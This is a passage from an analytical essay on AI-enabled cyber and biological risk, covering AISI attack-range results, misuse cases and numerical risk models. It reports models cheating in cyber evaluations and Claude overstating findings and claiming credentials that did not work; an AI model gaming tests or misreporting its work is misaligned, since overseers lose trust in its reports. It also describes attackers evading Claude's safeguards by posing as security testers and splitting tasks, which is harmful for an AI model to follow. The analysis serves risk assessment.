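
### What more computation buys

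A model on the range can retry a failed step, or try something else, until it runs out of tokens, so its chance of passing a step depends partly on how much computation someone pays for. This matters a great deal, and the equal-steps calculation simplifies it.

Folkerts and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps to the agents' average progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and progress showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no extra technical skill to get this gain.

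Retrying explains some of this. Suppose a model has a one in 20 chance of passing a hard step on each try. Five tries give it a 23% chance and fifty give it 92%, so ten times the budget can turn a bottleneck into an easy step without any change to the model. If the chance per try is one in 1,000, fifty tries still give it only a 5% chance. More computation therefore helps little unless the model can already complete the step occasionally.

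AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on a simulated network and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest models had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos checkpoint had already completed most of the steps.

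A low token budget can also create a bottleneck that exists only in the test. AISI's set of separate tasks includes six that take a human more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. McFadyen and colleagues argue that tests with a fixed budget increasingly understate what new models can do, because newer models make better use of large budgets and solve harder tasks with them.

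AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when its token budget rose tenfold. If that trend continued, raising its average from 16 steps to 32 would take around 500 times as many tokens and cost about $40,000 per run. No one has shown that the trend continues that far, and a step the model cannot do at all would break it. Two months later, a better model was finishing some of its runs within 100 million tokens, so waiting for the next model was cheaper than buying more computation to get past the hard steps.

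Testing an open-weight model before its release measures what it can do at the computing prices of the time. If those prices fall tenfold, people who could afford 100 million tokens will be able to afford a billion, and the same model will get further along the attack chain.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In March, Folkerts and colleagues reported that the newest models were the first to complete any of its steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

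The earlier Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 didn't finish the range either. AISI noted that Mythos got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer Mythos checkpoint later finished the range in three of ten runs.

This is the most abrupt change in AISI's results, and it looks more like the removal of a last bottleneck than any result on The Last Ones. While models were stuck on the IT sections, their failed runs could not show whether the industrial steps were a second barrier. When a checkpoint got through the IT sections, the industrial steps did not stop it in at least three runs. Historical cases such as Aum Shinrikyo also can't show whether the later steps were barriers, because an early failure left those steps untested.

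The change also came between two versions of the same model. AISI concludes that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". So a developer that tests a checkpoint some weeks before release may be testing a less capable model than the one it publishes. If the weights are open, the problem continues after release, because anyone can train the model further.

Three completions in ten imply about 84% reliability per step on Cooling Tower, which AISI divided into seven steps, and 96% on The Last Ones, which it divided into 32. A larger step gives a model more opportunities to fail, so the difference doesn't mean that the industrial steps in Cooling Tower are harder in any useful sense.

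### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months combines two comparisons. On individual tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model even when it was released. The lag is longer on the ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, but AISI gives those results less weight because it has so few ranges.

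When AISI published the estimate in July, it cautioned that it did not predict whether open models would match the jumps seen in April. Within weeks, the open model Kimi K3 partly matched them, averaging 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completing one run in ten. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence.

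The first model that anyone could download completed the simulated attack less than four months after the first model of any kind did. By average steps, Kimi K3 resembles Opus 4.6, which was five months old. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished in six or seven runs out of ten. First completion is the most alarming measure of the lag because a single lucky run is enough to close the gap.

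On harder tests the gap is much wider. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measured how far they got in developing an attack on each. The last and most serious milestone is running code of the attacker's choice. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 reached it for none, although it scored 32% for overall progress, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%.

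Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills, found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as substantially more reliable over long tasks than earlier open-weight models. But on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real systems, Kimi K3 made progress without a single verified success. It still fails at the hardest technical step in a long chain, but that may not matter to an attacker whose targets are as vulnerable as AISI's range.

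The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones in AISI's July tests, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra appears to have no public result on that range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did this work with OpenAI.

### The first completion as a threshold

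Anterola and colleagues set their lowest cyber threshold at the first full completion of The Last Ones because they think it marks a "genuine capability-regime transition". Reaching this threshold would require stronger safeguards. They note that no model from before 2026 finished the range, and that the first models to do so were those OpenAI and AISI had separately recognised as crossing a meaningful line. Higher thresholds would cover models that find software flaws on their own and models that can break into well-defended targets.

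The proposal counts completed attack chains, which cause most of the harm. An attacker with many possible targets doesn't need a high success rate. A model that succeeds in one in ten attacks on unprotected networks could break into a hundred networks in a thousand attempts.

The agreement between the companies and AISI is weaker support than it seems, because AISI based its conclusion about Mythos Preview partly on this same range. The observed date of the transition also depends on how many times each model is tested. If Opus 4.6 could finish 5% of the time, it would still have had a 60% chance of failing all ten of its runs. With a hundred runs, AISI might have seen the first completion in February. The usual 95% confidence interval for no completions in ten runs extends up to 31%, and the interval for three in ten extends down to 7%, so these results can't establish whether models first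 became able to finish the range in April or only began finishing it more often.

Some completions may also involve cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reached the end by exploiting a flaw in the test would be counted as completing the chain without passing the steps, so someone has to check how each successful run reached the end.

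The largest objection is that the range leaves out most of what protects a real company. It has no defenders or security monitoring, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI add that its designers deliberately included a path through it, which a real network may not have. The model also starts inside the network. If an attacker gets into a real network one time in 20, a 60% chance of completing the attack from there means a 3% chance overall.

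Defenders would also make it harder to substitute computation for skill. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who ended the attack, only 19% of otherwise successful runs would succeed, cutting the newer Mythos checkpoint's rate from 60% to about 12%. A model that needed fifty tries at a hard step would do even worse, because each try could alert someone. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, poorly defended and vulnerable company networks that an attacker has already entered. It says that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

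The first completion is still a reasonable point at which to add safeguards. It is easy to measure, and waiting for proof against a defended network would mean waiting until the danger was larger. But the threshold is harder to apply to open-weight models, because publishing weights is irreversible. Kimi K3's single completion would have triggered the proposed requirement, and its existing safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the tests. However, the two governments published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The threshold would have been useful for only a few days, and only if the company had been willing to delay.

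## Recorded criminal and state misuse

Google and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of people misusing their models. Unlike simulated attacks, which measure a model's capabilities, records like these show what attackers ask AI to do and occasionally what stopped them afterwards.

### Measuring a step by its cost

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The figure counts attempts, not successful attacks. Many of the uses they list were mundane, such as looking up a publicly reported software flaw or making a scam email more persuasive. From these records and others, they chose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting unknown flaws, and two common ways of attacking websites.

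To find the bottlenecks, ten Google security experts estimated how many working days it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed an attacker who was as skilled as the median Google security expert and had no AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into money and called any stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

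| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The middle column totals 34, or 2.6 bottlenecks per attack. The 10% cut-off is generous, since seven equally expensive stages would take 14% each and all count as bottlenecks. Even so, the figures suggest that most of these attacks had more than one expensive stage. They rest on the judgement of one or two experts per attack, all from the same company, and exclude failed attacks.

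Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is a "cost collapse", in which expensive stages of an attack become cheap. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which has helped to limit complex attacks to well-funded groups. Rodriguez's team proposes tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation.

Probabilities multiply along a chain, but costs add up. If the steps cost $c_1$ to $c_n$, an attacker with budget $B$ can afford

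$$\text{number of attacks} = \frac{B}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

Based on the survey's averages, if weaponization were free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were also free, it would pay for 2.2 times as many.

If an attack has five equally expensive steps and they become free one at a time, the first four removals multiply the number of attacks the attacker can afford by 1.25, 1.33, 1.5 and 2. After the fifth, money no longer limits the attacker. Under the product rule, by contrast, removing each equally hard step multiplied the chance of success by the same factor. The last-bottleneck argument is therefore stronger for attackers who are short of money or time than for those whose main problem is failure. Cost can also be misleading, because some steps are cheap but unlikely to work. Sending a deceptive email costs almost nothing, but most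 recipients ignore it.

In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. That result is now dated, because newer models can finish a 32-step simulated attack.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms running defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

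Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

If people still do 10 to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, but that doesn't necessarily make each attempt more likely to succeed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and does not say where the other attempts stopped, so we can't tell from this campaign which step was the bottleneck. The human approvals don't show that those decisions were the bottleneck, because the operators may have kept them to stay in control, even if Claude could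 have made them.

Unreliable results limited the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported having credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic calls this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside critics have mostly questioned whether Anthropic's account can be verified. AI CERTs, a commercial site, mentions researchers who urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic's report named no victims and included no technical indicators that other security teams could look for. Its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work rests on records that only Anthropic holds. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends. None of this makes the account false.

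### Which steps attackers hand to AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts each account's use of Claude by ATT&CK technique. Of these accounts, 69% had sought help building tools, mostly malware, and 65% had sought help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude for lateral movement, one of the stages that held models back on AISI's simulated network.

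So attackers mostly used AI to prepare, and much less often to work inside a network they had entered. This may be because Claude was poor at the later steps, because the attackers didn't need help with them, or because Anthropic banned their accounts before they got that far. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, which have different implications for a better model.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More accounts were asking for help with live operations. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

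Their score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. They chose not to multiply these factors, as is usual, because the result would be zero whenever one was missing, and they wanted to notice someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate. But they say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rising score is not evidence of more completed attack chains.

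### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI directly carried out or coordinated parts of the attack:

- A lone French-speaking activist tracked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign on stolen credentials for AI services.
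- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.
- A Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for security products detecting its malware, then rewrite the malware until they no longer did.
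- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month.

A small party's website is probably easier to enter than a government agency, which may explain why the activist's success rate of one in three looks better than GTG-1002's. The Russian case is more relevant to adaptive defence. After a piece of malware was detected, its makers used to need weeks to rebuild it (an illustrative figure). If AI does that work in hours, detection delays them much less. Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory".

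In some cases, a barrier held. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. This speed let the attacker try many routes, but none of them reached the model.

Anthropic stresses that people kept control of what mattered most to them, including choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. It reports that in several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. The company concludes that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals. Its cases support this for some kinds of intrusion, but Anthropic selected them as the most notable and says they are not typical.

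### When money is the hard part

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that making money from stolen bank passwords in the United States was harder than stealing them. Criminals had passwords "in considerable numbers", they wrote in a passage quoted on Michael Tsai's blog, but found it extremely hard to empty the accounts.

The difficulty comes from American fraud rules, which protect consumers whose passwords are stolen and let banks reverse transfers that the customer did not authorise. A thief therefore needs a "mule", an accomplice, often unwitting, who receives the reversible transfer and sends money on by a method that nobody can reverse. Suppose a thief moves $1,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $100 and forwards $900. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $1,000 back from the mule, so the thief has in effect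 stolen $900 from the mule rather than from the victim.

*Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that the bottleneck is recruiting mules, not stealing credentials. Herley, who co-wrote it, went further in a talk, *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, calling credential theft "a terrible business opportunity".

This kind of limit follows the strict weakest-link rule, not the product rule. If a gang has 10,000 passwords but enough mules to empty only 100 accounts, then

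$$\text{accounts emptied} = \min(\text{passwords},\ \text{mule capacity}) = 100$$

An AI that doubles the number of mules raises the answer from 100 to 200, but doubling the supply of passwords leaves it at 100. So AI help with a step that attackers can already do as often as they need may add nothing, even if it works extremely well.

There are exceptions. AI could sort the 10,000 passwords and pick out the richest accounts, so that each mule moved more money. AI may also help recruit mules, since recruitment is partly persuasion. And criminals can change how they get paid. The ShinyHunters affiliates threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid, which doesn't require a mule to drain a bank account.

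Spam sales were similarly limited by access to banks. Researchers examined three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. They found that a handful of banks handled payment for 95% of the drugs, fake luxury goods and software on sale. Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* reported that three banks served most of the sales. Spammers were already sending enormous numbers of messages, so a tool that wrote more would not have helped a seller who had no bank. It might still have helped other sellers by writing better messages that persuaded more people to buy.

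### Audiences, video calls and rockets

Anthropic's 2026 cases show similar limits outside cybercrime. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but hardly anyone seemed to respond. The agency could produce articles easily but still had trouble finding readers. The influence operations that reached the widest real audiences used state radio and television. However, Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build a following, which partly explains their small audiences.

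In two weeks, a network of fraudulent dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 users. Claude couldn't appear on live video calls, so the operators hired real people for the calls and mixed them in with the personas at a ratio of about one to three. A test of whether AI could run the whole scam alone would have missed this combination of AI and hired people.

Physical work can also limit misuse. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The group still had to build and fly the rocket, and as far as Anthropic knew, it had no working weapon. The software could have caused the failure, so the test does not show that hardware was the problem.

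Anthropic's five biological cases are harder to read as attack chains. They involve working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The clearest finding concerns a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

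### What incident records leave out

Failed and undetected attempts are mostly missing from these records, so the records can overstate or understate how much misuse is elaborate. For example, if a company detected half of ten elaborate campaigns and a tenth of 100 simple ones, elaborate campaigns would make up a third of its records but only 9% of actual misuse. If skilled attackers hide better than beginners, the records would instead understate the elaborate share.

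Unlike the Active Site trial, the records also have no comparison group. The activist who broke into 14 organisations might have broken into two without AI, or ten. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it has to guess what the same person would have done with other tools. The dating apps might well have existed without Claude, but with more hired staff and fewer conversations.

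Even a complete record of these groups' attacks would have covered somewhat old technology. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the 2026 cases. Strong safeguards and restricted access may explain that. If so, the record is little help in predicting what attackers would do with an equally capable model that had neither.

The misuse risk of open-weight models is especially hard to judge from recorded cases. Anthropic could study these campaigns because the attackers sent their requests through its servers. When attackers run a downloaded model, investigators have only the traces left on the victim's machines. One of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report was already running a self-hosted model alongside Claude. If attackers move to such models, AI developers could report fewer cases while misuse grows.

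## Numerical risk models and expert forecasts

Recorded cases provide little evidence about attacks that nobody has yet carried out, so risk modellers try to assess these attacks by estimating each part of an attack chain and multiplying the results.

### Six numbers for a lone attacker

The model by Righetti mentioned earlier covers individuals, or groups of up to five, who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six numbers:

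$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with enough money to try. $L$ is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who would also manage practical tasks such as setting up the laboratory and avoiding the police. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

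He then asks what would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, a panel of judges rates graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The arrows in the table show his changes. The last row is calculated from the others.

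| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: people with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $L$: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| $O$: would manage the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

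$E$ stays at 20% and $D$ at 2.5 million deaths.

The evidence for these numbers varies widely. $A$ comes from American degree statistics scaled up to the world, and $D$ comes from natural pandemics. For $L$, some of the experts he interviewed thought that even someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. For $O$, he looked at other difficult crimes. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, but 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. $E$ is the product of three probabilities: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up.

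### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

Righetti allows for uncertainty by giving most inputs a range and running the calculation 100,000 times with randomly drawn values. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%).

The table's rounded figures give almost the same answer. Today, about 20,000 biology PhDs could carry out a release, and at 0.3 per million a year they would produce 0.006 successful releases a year. The other two groups bring the total to 0.008. A fifth of these become epidemics, which gives an epidemic risk of 0.16% a year. With AI, the same calculation gives 1.1%.

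If AI changed only the laboratory success rates, the risk would rise about fourfold. It rises sevenfold if the share of people without biology PhDs who try also doubles. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

Only the laboratory gain for STEM graduates comes from the scenario. He adds the assumptions that AI would also double the success rate of biology PhDs and raise everyone else's tenfold.

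The practical side, $O$, doesn't change at all, even though the scenario includes an AI that plans attacks well. He assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI would help with planning, but the few amateurs who can make a virus today are unusually able people, and many of the newcomers would not be. The sevenfold rise is therefore not a measurement of what happens when two barriers fall. (His tables also label $O$ as the share who would be caught, although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

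He also gives three different values of $O$ for people without biology PhDs: 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% with the table's other figures gives a tenfold rise, to about 2% a year.

### Whether it amounts to a jump

A rise in annual risk from 0.15% to 1.05% means going from one epidemic in about 670 years to one in 95. That is a large increase, but even at the higher level there would be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the next decade.

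If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, the table implies about 2.6 attempts a year now and 5.2 with AI. The share of attempts that end in the release of a working virus would rise from 0.3% to 1.1%. Nearly 99% would still fail, so this is not the last-bottleneck case.

This model also has no threshold at which risk jumps. Once the willingness to try has doubled, each extra percentage point of STEM graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.06 percentage points to the annual risk. The rise would be sudden only if a single AI release produced most of the ten-point gain, which the model takes as an input and does not predict.

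The Active Site trial gives some idea of how close mid-2025 models were to providing a ten-point gain. The share of novices who completed its core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. The 95% interval ran from roughly 9 points lower to 6 points higher, which excludes a ten-point gain even though the tasks were easier than the ones Righetti has in mind. But the trial lasted eight weeks, while Righetti allows three months, and newer models may do better.

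Time matters in his model because most would-be attackers give up. He estimates that of those who put in a month of work, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. At present, most of the STEM graduates who would succeed are willing to spend at least a year. If AI cut the time needed from a year to three months, four times as many people would last long enough. An AI that helped only the most persistent attackers would add much less.

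In another scenario, AI also helps to identify a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000, because an epidemic would be worse.

Righetti's estimates of deaths probably understate the average. He reports 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 14,000 with AI, but these are the medians of his simulations, and the possible outcomes include a few enormous epidemics that raise the average. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the level OpenAI's framework treats as severe harm. Using the average instead of the median would put the scenario well above that level.

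### What other forecasters thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but the report they reviewed contained his numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

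He had already drawn on a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, carried out with the Forecasting Research Institute and published in 2025. The median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of making the virus was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year, but individual answers were spread over several orders of magnitude. Both groups split into two camps on whether a suitable virus is already known, one confident that it is and the other confident that it isn't. Some respondents seem to have misread that question.

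Righetti did not always follow the survey. The respondents thought that between 1 and 100 in every million biology PhDs would try such an attack each year. He considered some of the answers unreasonably high and used 0.3 per million. He may well be right, but a modeller who can overrule the experts on the most uncertain number has a lot of control over the result.

The median expert in the survey gave a STEM graduate only a 10% chance of obtaining the necessary genetic material, even if suppliers did not have to screen orders. Some experts put the chance far higher, and Righetti notes that the answers depended on whether better screening became mandatory.

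In his model, a safeguard that cut $O$ to a tenth of its present value for everyone would lower the yearly risk with AI to about 0.1%, below today's level without AI. If it worked only on people without biology PhDs, the risk would fall to about 0.3%, twice today's level. A safeguard against novices would therefore remove most of the added risk, but most of the remaining risk would come from trained biologists.

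### SaferAI's cyber models

Cyberattacks are common enough that modellers can start from real data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of attacks, ranging from ransomware against small companies to the disruption of infrastructure. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each ATT&CK tactic.

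The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the others, the researchers used language models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

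The estimates were combined by first turning each expert's best guess and confidence interval for each factor into a probability distribution. A computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's distributions, calculated the yearly damage, and repeated this many times for each expert. The pooled results show how far the experts disagree, but a single outlier can dominate the average. If eight experts expect damage of $1 million and the ninth expects $100 million, the average is $12 million.

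In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the total risk. It brought in more attackers, let them try more often, made success more likely and increased the damage. The contribution of each factor to the rise varied by type of attack.

The experts and simulated experts expected AI to help most with three of the 14 ATT&CK tactics: initial access, execution (running malicious code on the victim's machine) and impact (doing the damage itself). But the amount of help they expected varied widely even within each tactic. The results do not show a single decisive step, or that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones.

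SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The human experts' confidence varied widely, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often predicted a smaller rise in the quantities, and they were more certain. If the humans were right, eight of the nine models may therefore understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

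The test scores are also out of date. Anterola and colleagues put the best result on Cybench at about 93%. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, a better model gets the same score, so an estimate based on that score stops rising even if the danger keeps growing.

### Two answers for the same attack

Anterola and colleagues tried to combine estimates of this kind with results from AISI's simulated network. Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each phase of an attack on a large company gave 0.084. In the simulation, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished six of ten runs, a success rate of 0.60. The researchers describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity, about sevenfold apart, and leave the conflict unresolved.

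The phase estimates came from SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies. The right-hand column of the table adds a calculation of what would happen if the attacker could make two independent attempts at each phase.

| Phase | Estimated chance | Needed in the simulation? | With a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | Yes | 100% |
| Initial access | 60% | No | |
| Execution | 50% | Yes | 75% |
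| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | Yes | 91% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | Yes | 88% |
| Collecting data | 90% | Yes | 99% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | Yes | 98% |
| Impact or making money | 80% | No | |
| All phases | 8.4% | | |
| Phases needed in the simulation | 17% | | 58% |

Part of the gap arises because the estimate includes breaking in and collecting a ransom, while the simulation does not. Leaving out those two phases raises the estimate from 8.4% to 17% and shrinks the gap from about sevenfold to about three and a half times.

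Dependence between the phases could explain some of the rest, if the experts gave average chances instead of conditional ones. But an attacker has to pass every phase, so however closely success at one phase predicts success at the next, the overall chance cannot exceed the 50% for execution. Dependence alone therefore can't produce a true rate of 60%. It could produce 50%, which is well within the 95% interval of 26% to 88% for six successes in ten runs. However, all ten runs used the same AI model on the same network, so differences in skill between attackers, the usual reason for dependence, played no part.

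The estimates may be wrong for this attack. SaferAI made them for ransomware and published them four months before any AI finished the simulation. Anterola and colleagues call their use of the estimates a placeholder. When they tried more and less optimistic values for lateral movement and exfiltration, the two phases that had held AI models back, the result varied only between about 0.05 and 0.12. To match the simulation, the five uncertain phases would need an average success rate of about 90% instead of 70%.

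The simulation is also easier than a real target, which could account for all of the remaining gap. With no defenders, an AI can fail without consequences and try again. If the experts were thinking of a single try, a second try at each phase would raise 17% to 58%, almost exactly the observed rate. Similarly, defenders who stopped about a fifth of attackers at each of the five phases would lower the simulation's 60% to about 17%.

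Either weak estimates or missing defenders could therefore explain the remaining difference alone, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Running the same AI against a defended network would help distinguish their effects. Until then, 60% is too high for a complete attack on a real company, which would also have to start with a break-in.

Anterola and colleagues use the 60% figure to calculate harm. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. If they had used 8.4% for attacks on large companies, the total would have been about $52 billion. The sevenfold difference between the two percentages changes the total by less than a quarter because most of the estimated harm comes from simple, high-volume crimes such as phishing.

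The two methods seem to define an attempt differently. The harm table in the same calculation assumes that attacks on large companies already succeed half the time without AI, which is inconsistent with a chain estimate of 8.4% if both figures describe the same attacks.

### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates of biological risk are almost impossible to check against events. The usual statistical test could rule out a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic only after about 285 years without one. Anterola and colleagues consider this a difference in kind from cybersecurity, where breach reports and simulations can correct a bad estimate, and they decline to give a number for biological risk. But even in cybersecurity, their starting estimate of worldwide damage is $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

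The most uncertain inputs also tend to have the most influence on the result. Righetti's range for the share of biology PhDs who would try an attack spans a factor of 100. The table shows how the result changes when that share varies and the other inputs stay at his central estimates.

| Biology PhDs who would try, per million a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic now | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
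| 0.03 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.7 |

With the highest figure, today's risk without AI is greater than his central estimate of the risk with AI. AI then adds more risk in absolute terms but less in relative terms. The sevenfold rise therefore depends partly on a guess about the motives of virologists.

The historical record gives a weak check on the number of attempts. At 2.6 a year, there would be about 80 in three decades, but a database that Righetti cites lists 13 people who pursued biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Either most attempts never become public, or his figures for people with little training are too high. He gives one reason to suspect the first, which is that the United States has had about eight public incidents this century involving ricin, a plant poison, but some experts told him that more than ten people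 a year intend to use it.

The cyber estimate also depends on the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attacks by 2% to 20%, depending on the type of attack, and halving those percentages would halve the added harm. They warn that with autonomous AI, the number of attacks could stop depending on the number of criminals, in which case their figures would be too low.

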